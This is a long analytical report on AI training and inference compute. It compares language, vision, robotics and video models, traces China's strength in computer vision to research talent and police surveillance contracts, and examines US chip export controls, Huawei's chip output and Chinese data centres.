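L is the loss, D is the amount of training data and N is the number of parameters. A and B are constants that set the scale, and the exponents α and β determine how fast the loss falls as data and parameters increase. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data and parameters, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants and exponents separately for each kind of model and data.

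The first two terms shrink more and more slowly as the data and the model grow. If α is 0.3, doubling the data cuts the first term by 19%, and another cut of 19% requires doubling the data again. A developer who keeps enlarging the model without adding data will eventually shrink the second term to almost nothing, but the first will not change. Chinchilla's developers found that a model does best when its size and the amount of training data are balanced.

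Compute enters because both N and D cost arithmetic. For each piece of text, a standard language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and about twice as much work again to adjust the parameters afterwards. That makes six FLOP:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text). At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), very close to Epoch AI's figure. Doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of training text quadruples the compute.

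Researchers have also fitted simpler laws that relate loss directly to compute with a single exponent. Sartor and Thompson collect the exponents that an OpenAI team found for several kinds of data. The last two columns follow from these exponents and cover only the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

| Data | Exponent | Fall in loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
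|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | 10% | 1.9 million times |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% | 140 times |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% | 38 times |

Sartor and Thompson conclude that language models improve much less with each increase in compute than models in other fields do. Some of the difference may come from the method, because the fitted formula for language omits a constant like E that the formulas for images and video include, and omitting it tends to make the exponent look smaller. The exponents are also only a loose guide to face recognition or object detection, because the image models in the comparison generated tiny pictures and did not recognise anything.

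### Where more compute stops paying

A low exponent makes progress in language expensive. How much people will pay for that progress depends on what a further fall in error is worth.

In a narrow task, extra training compute may soon be worth very little. Suppose a number-plate reader at a car park misreads one plate in 1,000, and ten times the training compute would cut that to one in 1,500. The owner would probably gain more from installing a brighter lamp. Epoch AI's list is consistent with this. Segment Anything and DINOv2, two well-known Meta vision models from 2023, each used less than a third of the compute that Noisy Student used in 2019. Over much the same period, the compute used by the largest language models rose about 600-fold, from T5-11B to GPT-4. However, the list can't show that smaller gains in accuracy caused this difference. Companies may have moved their money to language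 because it looked more profitable, and vision models often have to be small because they will run on cheap chips.

Robotics models are not yet good enough, but developers lack the data to make much larger ones worthwhile. Epoch AI finds that models for manipulation, such as folding laundry, still struggle with dexterity and unfamiliar situations. It also finds that the largest typically use about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields, but doubts that a lack of compute is holding them back. By mid-2025 the share was even smaller for some leading models, such as Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, which used about 0.1% as much compute as Grok 4.

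Sartor and Thompson describe a shortage of data for training robots. Language developers can collect text from the internet, but there is no comparable store of robot movements. Much of the data comes from people steering robots by hand, so one robot yields at most 24 hours of data a day, and every type of robot and every new setting needs its own examples. In the scaling law, D therefore stays small, and the first term stays large whatever the size of the model.

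Robotics may come to need far more chips than it does now if developers can get robots trained in simulators to perform as well in the real world. Simulators use compute to generate training data, for example by letting a robot practise in a virtual kitchen, but models that do well there often do badly in a real one. Across 327 papers on robot learning, Sartor and Thompson found that performance improves with data, model size and compute, and improves faster than in language. The evidence on compute is thin, as only one of the papers had tested it at several scales.

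Compute figures for robot models also include a good deal of compute used to train the models they are built on. Google DeepMind built its 2023 robot model RT-2 on PaLI-X, a model for images and text. Epoch AI puts RT-2 at 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP and PaLI-X at 5.6 × 10²³, so learning to move a robot arm accounted for only a few per cent of the total. The underlying model need not be a frontier model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), existing smaller models are already good enough for language tasks in robotics, such as working out what a command means, and robotics laboratories mostly try to scale up their own models on their own data.

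Both limits are weaker for general-purpose models. Learning contract law makes a chatbot more useful but would not help a face recogniser, and a chatbot always has another subject, language or programming library to learn. A small fall in loss can improve performance on thousands of tasks, and the developer can spread the cost over everyone who pays for any of them.

Size does not guarantee a better model, all the same. GPT-4.5 took about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times as much as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than an updated version of Sonnet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

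Breadth also explains why video generation needs so much computing power for a computer vision task. A detector only has to recognise a car, while a generator has to produce a convincing car from any angle, in any weather, moving realistically, and do the same for everything else a user might ask for. Movie Gen Video took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that the Chinese company MiniMax spent about $18 million on compute for the final training of its video generator Hailuo 02, though the figure could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. At the middle of the prices and utilisation they assume, $18 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of GPT-4's total and over 10,000 times what YOLOX-X took. The computing power a country needs to be strong in computer vision can therefore vary greatly depending on which vision systems it builds.

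Biology's computing needs are harder to estimate. Epoch AI's comparison of language and vision models includes one model that it also classes as biology, Meta's Galactica, which used 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in training. Galactica is a language model trained on scientific papers and other scientific data, so it is a poor guide to what a program that only predicts protein shapes would need.

### Running a model in a camera or a data centre

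Narrow systems are much cheaper at inference too, and they can often run without a data centre.

A compact detector that needs 10 billion FLOP per picture and checks ten pictures a second performs 10¹¹ FLOP per second, about one ten-thousandth of an H100's peak. A small chip inside the camera can do this, so the camera can send out a line of text, such as a number plate and a time, instead of a video stream. A million such cameras would together do as much arithmetic as about 100 H100s at peak speed. A city that monitors its streets this way therefore needs many cheap chips but hardly any scarce ones such as the H100.

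A large language model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. Active parameters are the ones the model uses at a given moment, and in many large models they are only a fraction of the total. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. If so, a 1,000-token reply takes about one second of an H100's time at peak speed, and several times as long in practice.

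An agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, uses far more computation. For example, it may write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. A job that involves writing a million pieces of text would take about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at Nesov's figure. The camera would need over three months to do that much arithmetic. It is also about twice what researchers at the University of Toronto used in 2012 to train AlexNet, the image recogniser that made neural networks popular.

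Memory is the other obstacle. At one byte per parameter, a detector with ten million parameters takes up about ten megabytes, while a model with a trillion takes up a terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it takes 13 of them just to hold the larger model. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 each had several trillion parameters and needed several terabytes of fast memory across closely linked chips to run efficiently. A thousand phones have plenty of memory in total, but the connections between them are much too slow to run such a model efficiently.

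Counting FLOP alone is therefore a poor way to measure a country's capacity for inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand seems to be growing even faster, according to a May 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

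Where a model runs does not reliably indicate how much computing power it took to train. In 2024 Apple trained one language model to run on its phones and another to run on its servers. Epoch AI estimates that the server model took 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the phone model 4.5 × 10²³. Even the phone model took more than twice as much training compute as ViT-22B.

### How accurate the estimates are

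Few developers publish their training compute, so most of these figures are estimates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains how Epoch AI makes them. Where it can, Epoch AI calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation rate. If it has too little information for either method, it may compare the model's test scores with those of other models.

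Each estimate has a label that indicates its 90% range. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative. That label implies a 90% range of 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI's reasoning points to a narrower range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

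The main comparison holds even with errors of this size. If the figure for Grok 4 were 31 times too high and the one for ViT-22B three times too low, Grok 4 would still have used about 28 times as much compute as ViT-22B. But such errors could easily change the order of models with similar compute estimates, such as ViT-22B, Galactica and GR00T-N1.5.

Missing data are a bigger problem for judging the current position. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. Outside guesses for these models differ widely. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, suggests about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5, while Nesov, replying in the December thread, considers 3 × 10²⁶ for its sibling, Fable 5.

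The estimate of 160,000 chips for Grok 4 leaves out the developer's experiments, as even an exact figure would. It is therefore closer to a minimum than to the number of chips a company would need to develop such a model from scratch.

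## How China became strong in computer vision

Vision research in the 2010s needed few chips, and Chinese buyers could order them freely. Skilled researchers, large image collections and paying customers were harder to find. Of these, China had the researchers first, partly thanks to an American company.

### Where the researchers came from

In 1998 Microsoft opened a laboratory in Beijing, now called Microsoft Research Asia. Its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later scored China's and America's strengths in AI in *AI Superpowers*. The laboratory trained many Chinese computer scientists who then left for universities and start-ups. In 2015 four of its researchers, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, published ResNet, a neural network design for recognising images. Neural networks process an image in a series of layers, and earlier designs became less accurate when they had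 too many. In ResNet, each small group of layers passes its input along unchanged and adds a learned correction, so a network can have more than 100 layers and still train well. ResNet won that year's ImageNet contest, then the main competition in image recognition, and today's language models also add learned corrections to an unchanged input.

Tang Xiaoou built up a vision laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and for several years he also led a group at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. In 2014 his team published face recognition software that outscored people on a standard test of matching photographs, and he co-founded SenseTime the same year. Three graduates of Tsinghua University in Beijing had founded its rival, Megvii, in 2011, and Jian Sun left Microsoft to become Megvii's chief scientist in 2016.

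American universities trained some of the founders too. Zhu Long of Yitu, a Shanghai company, has a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Zhou Xi of CloudWalk has one from the University of Illinois.

### Cameras, contracts and data

Hikvision and Dahua, both founded in Hangzhou in 2001, grew into the world's two largest makers of surveillance cameras. A state-owned electronics group controls Hikvision, while Dahua began as a private company. They supplied cheap cameras in huge numbers and later added their own recognition software.

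Police forces and city governments were major customers and bought equipment through national programmes such as Skynet and Peaceful City. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) reports that in 2014 the government bought 755,134 surveillance cameras and awarded 1,899 contracts for facial recognition AI. Both figures rose in the following years.

A police contract could supply a firm with training data as well as money. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province hired a firm to build a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Street cameras film the same people repeatedly, from different angles and in different light, and a face-recognition system needs such examples to learn which differences to ignore. The firm can then reuse the data, or the algorithm it trained on them, in a product that helps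 shops recognise returning customers. Beraja and colleagues quote the founder of a leading Chinese AI company, who said in 2019 that government data were "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

American companies also had many pictures of faces. Google's researchers reported in 2015 training a face recogniser on between 100 million and 200 million of them. But the large American companies were more reluctant than Chinese ones to sell such software to the police. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police forces. Steady demand from the Chinese state may therefore have mattered as much as the pictures.

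### What the data did for firms

Beraja and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the data from the other benefits of a contract. They identified 7,837 Chinese firms working on facial recognition and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these firms, 919 got their first government contract from a public security agency.

The researchers could not see how much data each contract supplied, so they used the number of newer, high-resolution cameras per resident in the agency's prefecture, an administrative area below the province. They counted a contract as data-rich if the prefecture had more cameras per resident than the median at the time of the award, and as data-scarce otherwise. Both kinds of contract bring a firm money and a prestigious customer, so if commercial software output rose more after data-rich contracts, the data would be a likely reason.

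The measure of output was the number of products that each firm registered with China's industry ministry, which requires registration of new software and major upgrades. The records appear thorough: all 103 releases in Megvii's prospectus for a share sale were there. A neural network sorted the products by intended customer, so that a system for monitoring traffic in a "smart city" counted as government software and one for "smart retail" as commercial. In words, the statistical model is:

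cumulative releases = firm's usual level + effect of the date + change since the first contract + extra change if that contract was data-rich

The table gives the estimates for the last two terms, in numbers of products.

| Time since first contract | Commercial: change after data-scarce contract | Commercial: extra if data-rich | Government: change after data-scarce contract | Government: extra if data-rich |
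|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

After three years, the extra 1.9 commercial products equal 20.2% of what firms had produced before the contract. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 2.9, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The effect did not grow steadily, and at 18 months it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Commercial work did not suffer, although serving the police could easily have used up too much of the firms' staff and money.

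The firms that won data-rich contracts were older on average and had already released more software, 27.4 products against 21.2. However, output in the two groups did not diverge before the contracts, and it would have if the data-rich winners had already been growing faster. The estimates also held up when the economists controlled for the firms' earlier productivity, the value of the contract and the wealth of the prefecture. Leaving out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts from a firm's home province, made little difference either, so political connections are an unlikely explanation.

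Beraja and colleagues conclude that the data, or algorithms trained on them, contributed directly to the gain. Firms with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and managing data, so some of the gain might have come from learning to handle large datasets. But controlling for how much of this software firms had produced beforehand barely changed the result.

The study is good evidence that police data helped Chinese firms develop more commercial products. It is weaker evidence about China's position in the world, because it compares Chinese firms only with each other and counts releases without measuring their accuracy. All the firms also worked in a country that subsidised AI in other ways.

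### China's share of the best research

By the end of the 2010s, Chinese AI research was strong by measures more selective than the number of papers. CSET found that China published half as many AI papers in the top 5% by citations as the United States in 2010, and an equal number in 2019. Over that period, China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13% to 31%, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. These figures cover all of AI, but computer vision was one of the subjects where China's most influential work was concentrated. Citations from abroad made up 35% of all citations to highly cited Chinese papers.

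China is further ahead at the main vision conferences. The 2025 Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition conference (CVPR) accepted 2,878 of 13,008 submissions. Paper Copilot's *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* lists 8,192 authorships from China, 2,966 from the United States, and 636 from third-placed South Korea. Seven of the eight most frequent affiliations are universities or companies in mainland China or Hong Kong, led by Peking University, and the other is Meta. These figures count authors, so a paper with eight Chinese authors counts eight times.

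The International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), held in Hawaii later that year, seems to have had a similar balance between China and the United States. Greg Slabaugh, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, says that half of its papers came from Chinese researchers and 17% from American ones (Hussain, 2025, *Who is winning the global tech race*). Paper Copilot's *ICCV 2025 Venue Overview* lists 2,698 accepted papers, so these shares would mean about 1,350 from China and 460 from the United States. Slabaugh's figures are second-hand, from a newspaper, but their ratio of 2.9 to 1 is close to the 2.8 to 1 for CVPR authorships.

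Together with ETO's counts for 2019 to 2024, these ratios suggest that China's lead is smaller among higher-quality papers. China has 3.2 times the American share of all vision articles, somewhat less than three times at the two conferences, and 2.3 times as many articles in the most-cited tenth. The sources and years differ, so the comparison is only rough. Still, a large number of minor papers would not easily explain a lead of more than two to one among the most-cited articles.

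China's position is similar in remote sensing, the analysis of images and other data from satellites and aircraft. Hussain cites a study of 126,000 papers in which China produced nearly 47% of the research from 2021 to 2023 and the United States 9%.

### Foundational models and where they came from

The United States does better if we count the models that other vision systems build on. In 2020 Google published the Vision Transformer, or ViT, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. OpenAI's CLIP, released in January 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and captions to judge how well text describes an image. Later that year Meta published DINO, which learns useful features from unlabeled pictures. Meta's Segment Anything followed in 2023 and was trained on 11 million pictures and more than a billion outlines. Researchers around the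 world build on these four models.

Laboratories in China also produced influential designs, though it is sometimes unclear which country should get credit. ResNet and the Swin Transformer, a modified ViT that won the best-paper prize at ICCV in 2021, both came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. A database could credit them to China or to the United States, depending on whether it uses the location of the laboratory or of its owner. The American models have mixed origins too. Google did much of the work on ViT in its European offices, and Meta developed DINO with French research institutions.

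Counting researchers by nationality would change the results again. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong under Tang Xiaoou and worked for Microsoft in Beijing before joining Facebook's AI laboratory in the United States in 2016. There he led work on a training method that Meta later used for part of Segment Anything. That work counts as American by affiliation, although its leader learned the subject in China. Slabaugh similarly notes that including Chinese nationals who work abroad would widen China's lead at ICCV.

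Joint American and Chinese papers make the comparison even harder, as they do in AI research as a whole. China clearly leads in the amount of good vision research done on its territory, but it has no clear lead in foundational models, and many individual advances can't be clearly credited to one country.

### Results in face recognition tests

Tests of finished software avoid having to divide credit for ideas. In NIST's face recognition tests, developers may submit new algorithms every four months. In the one-to-one test, NIST sets each algorithm's matching threshold so that the algorithm wrongly accepts a fixed share of pairs showing different people, usually one in a million for photographs taken at borders. NIST then measures the false non-match rate, the share of pairs showing the same person that the algorithm wrongly rejects.

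One-to-many search is harder because every extra face in the database is another chance of a mistake. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million people, the size of NIST's largest database, would produce about 12 false matches on average. NIST (2021) therefore distinguishes investigation, where the software returns a list of candidates for a person to check, however weak the matches, from identification, where it returns only candidates above a threshold. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but scored too low to be distinguished from a false match.

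Chinese companies did very well in the first years of the current one-to-one test. In 2018 Yitu came first for the second year running, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute came second, two Russian companies came third and fourth, and Megvii came fifth (Biometric Update, *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*). In September 2019 Yitu led in three categories, Russia's VisionLabs in three others and Hikvision in one (Biometric Update, *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results*). But entry is voluntary, and Google and Amazon did not take part in those years, so the test could not show whether China had the best face recognition in the world.

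By March 2026 the most accurate entries came from Kazakhstan, the United States, China and Slovakia, among other countries. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* named CloudWalk as the Chinese company among them. In August France's IDEMIA Public Security reported that it ranked first in most one-to-many categories and made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than in 2025. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, an unknown American company, rose up the one-to-many rankings in September.

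When photographs are good, a high rank also means less than it may seem. The American company Iris ID ranked 112th on border photographs in March 2026, yet its software rejected only 1.08% of genuine pairs while accepting one in a million false pairs. Gaps between developers have been narrowing, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, and companies now also compete on matching faces in profile and searching larger databases.

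### What decides deployment

A police force that buys cameras has little reason to care who designed the underlying model. It needs software that is accurate enough, cameras that work in the rain, a low price and a supplier that can connect everything to its records. By this argument, China's applied strength matters more than the American origin of ViT or CLIP, especially since American companies published the trained models for anyone to download. The scale of Chinese procurement supports the argument. Beraja and colleagues count 28,023 government contracts between 2013 and 2019 that involved at least one facial recognition firm.

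A country can use its strength in applied AI more easily at home than abroad, because foreign buyers also consider who controls the supplier. When Chinese and Russian companies held the top places in NIST's one-to-one facial recognition test, the US State Department chose IDEMIA to screen passport applications. It said IDEMIA's software was more accurate than that of other companies outside China and Russia, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*. Other governments, however, have bought Chinese surveillance systems in large numbers.

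The argument also depends on foundational models remaining freely available. A Chinese firm can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but it would have to develop its own replacement if foreign companies stopped publishing better ones. This would be manageable for recognition, where training takes relatively little computing power, but a much bigger problem for video generation.

### The October 2019 listings

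In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which requires anyone supplying them with American goods or software to obtain a licence. They included Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, along with police bodies in Xinjiang. The department linked them to the repression and surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities there. It added CloudWalk in 2020.

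The listings restricted what the companies could buy from American suppliers, but Chinese police forces could still hire them, and the companies could still publish research and enter NIST's tests. In April 2022 SenseTime and CloudWalk held the top two places in the one-to-many test, ahead of IDEMIA and America's Paravision, according to Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*. ID Tech's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024) lists Megvii as tied for first in one-to-one matching in March 2024. That October SenseTime, CloudWalk and Megvii were still among the most accurate, although a Kazakh start-up led in four categories, according to Biometric Update's *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics image quality testing*.

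The companies had more trouble raising money. Megvii applied to sell shares in Hong Kong in August 2019, but the application lapsed. SenseTime had to postpone its Hong Kong share sale in December 2021, when the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company. It completed the sale later that month without American investors, and has since moved into general-purpose models.

Chinese companies were less prominent in NIST's rankings in 2026 than in 2018. The listings may be one reason, but developers in other countries have also improved. Earlier and later rankings also may not be comparable. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reports that NIST paused its tests in the summer of 2025, partly to introduce new datasets.

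A ban on American components also does limited damage to work that needs few of them. In 2021, almost two years after the US added it to the Entity List, Megvii published YOLOX, an object detector that took very little compute to train.

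## Why China is constrained in frontier general-purpose systems

China cannot make enough advanced AI chips, and American rules limit how many it can buy or rent. The shortage starts with the machines that print circuits, and it limits how many ideas Chinese laboratories can test. In late 2026 the best Chinese general-purpose models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test.

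### Printing the chips

A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do a chip's arithmetic, into the same area. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep ASML's machines that use it out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines and splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones, which it prints one after another on the same wafer. This takes longer and leaves more room for error.

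SMIC reached what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022. Experts had not thought it possible, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. But TSMC has advanced since then. In a September 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last until at least 2030. CSIS mentions reports that Huawei aimed to make chips in volume with its own extreme-ultraviolet machines by 2027, but Epoch AI doubts that Chinese machines will be ready before 2030.

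Some of the dies (pieces of silicon) on every wafer have a defect and do not work. If defects fall at random, the share that works, called the yield, shrinks exponentially as the dies get larger:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, which followed it, joins two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason for the change is yield, the share of dies that work. If 40% of the larger dies worked, 58% of the smaller ones would work on the same production line, and each wafer would supply about 44% more working silicon.

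*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yields for 7-nanometre chips below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC. Poor yields also affect what SMIC makes. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported in 2025 that SMIC used a fairly small part of its capacity for Ascend dies because phone processors, which are smaller, were more profitable.

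### Memory and Huawei's output

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies beside the processor. Thousands of tiny wires connect the memory to the processor. With slower memory, the processor spends more of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026.

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the largest Chinese maker, devoted 5,000 wafers a month to this memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 100,000 a month in 2028.

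Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. A language model first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the reply piece by piece, fetching its parameters from memory for each piece. For reading prompts, Huawei sells a version of its 950 chip called the 950PR, which probably uses a slower memory that China already makes in large quantities. Huawei puts the high-bandwidth memory in the 950DT, the version for writing replies.

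The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of Huawei's 2026 output. The last column converts them to H100 equivalents, counting each 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as 0.76, the figure Cottier and Bye use.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
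| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth | 80,000 | 40,000 |

These add up to 1.5 million chips and about 860,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Nvidia's expected output is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much compute. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory production, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than Nvidia is expected to make this year.

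Huawei's disadvantage is smaller for some uses than for others. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. If Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 for the 950DT is right, the B300 costs about twice as much, so it does about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, while the two chips are about equal in memory speed per dollar. The 950DT may therefore be a reasonable purchase for generating a model's replies, where memory speed matters most, but a poor one for training.

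Training also depends on software. According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia's CUDA programming tools are 12 years older than Huawei's, and developers complain that Huawei's tools crash and are poorly documented. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

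Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, which can all exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, but chips that are far apart have to share connections, which can become congested. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in connecting chips, though Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how well the system works.

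### American rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The chip limits depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with slower links. The H800 still did arithmetic as fast as an H100. CSIS counts 790,000 sales of the two chips before the department banned them in October 2023.

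Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fast memory but performs far fewer calculations per second. CSIS projected that China would receive 1.9 million chips of this model and a similar one in 2024 and 2025. In December 2024 the US government added the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which affected the chips China could make as well as those it could buy.

Policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the department required a licence for the chip, which froze orders from Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold none in China the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, and in July Nvidia announced that it would get licences.

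A January 2026 rule went further and opened the way to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. It caps exports to China at half of sales to American customers, which would allow about 890,000 chips, according to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the full quota would provide roughly as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. IAPS expects the exports to increase China's total processing power by over 250%, a much bigger effect, so it must assume a far lower baseline than Epoch AI does. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) considered sales of three million H200s and concluded that these would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

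The quota is a poor measure of how many chips China has received. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips in September even where licences existed. The article comes from a small news site, but if it is right, the American limit was not the only thing limiting sales.

Until late 2026 Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule could matter as much as any since 2022 because China has relied heavily on rented chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026),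 citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s, more than Huawei's output for the year.

### Horinger and the largest data centres

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how far China has come in concentrating many chips in one place. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can draw. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI chips need, enough for 286 megawatts in total. Blurred fans and a plume of water vapour suggested that three of the four were running.

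The researchers then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, and how many would fill the racks. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about 12% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Huawei could have a larger site that they missed, but they searched widely and found only two sites in China that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

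Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a fourth building will bring the Horinger site to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December. Colossus 1, an earlier site in Memphis, reached 100,000 in September 2024, so Horinger is about 27 months behind it. The gap is likely to widen. Horinger should reach 141,000 in early 2028, but the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the largest site will have about five million H100-equivalents by then, and Horinger will have fallen from 7% of the largest site's capacity to about 3%.

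China compares better with the United States in total computing power than in the size of its largest site, but its total is harder to estimate. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million (one passage says 4.8 million, but the components add up to 4.6). That is about three to one in chips, and the gap in compute is wider because China's chips are slower. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a Japanese bank's chart that credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States about 75% of frontier AI compute and China 15%, or five to one. The CSIS figures exclude smuggled chips, which make any total for China uncertain.

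American compute is also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds the equivalent of about five million H100s, around a quarter of the world's total. It separately estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the equivalent of about 1.7 million, which is almost twice what Huawei will make in 2026.

### Whether China can gather enough chips for one run

CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the leading American training runs, even if it has fewer chips in total than the United States. It thinks China could already assemble 100,000 chips and perhaps keep pace as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000.

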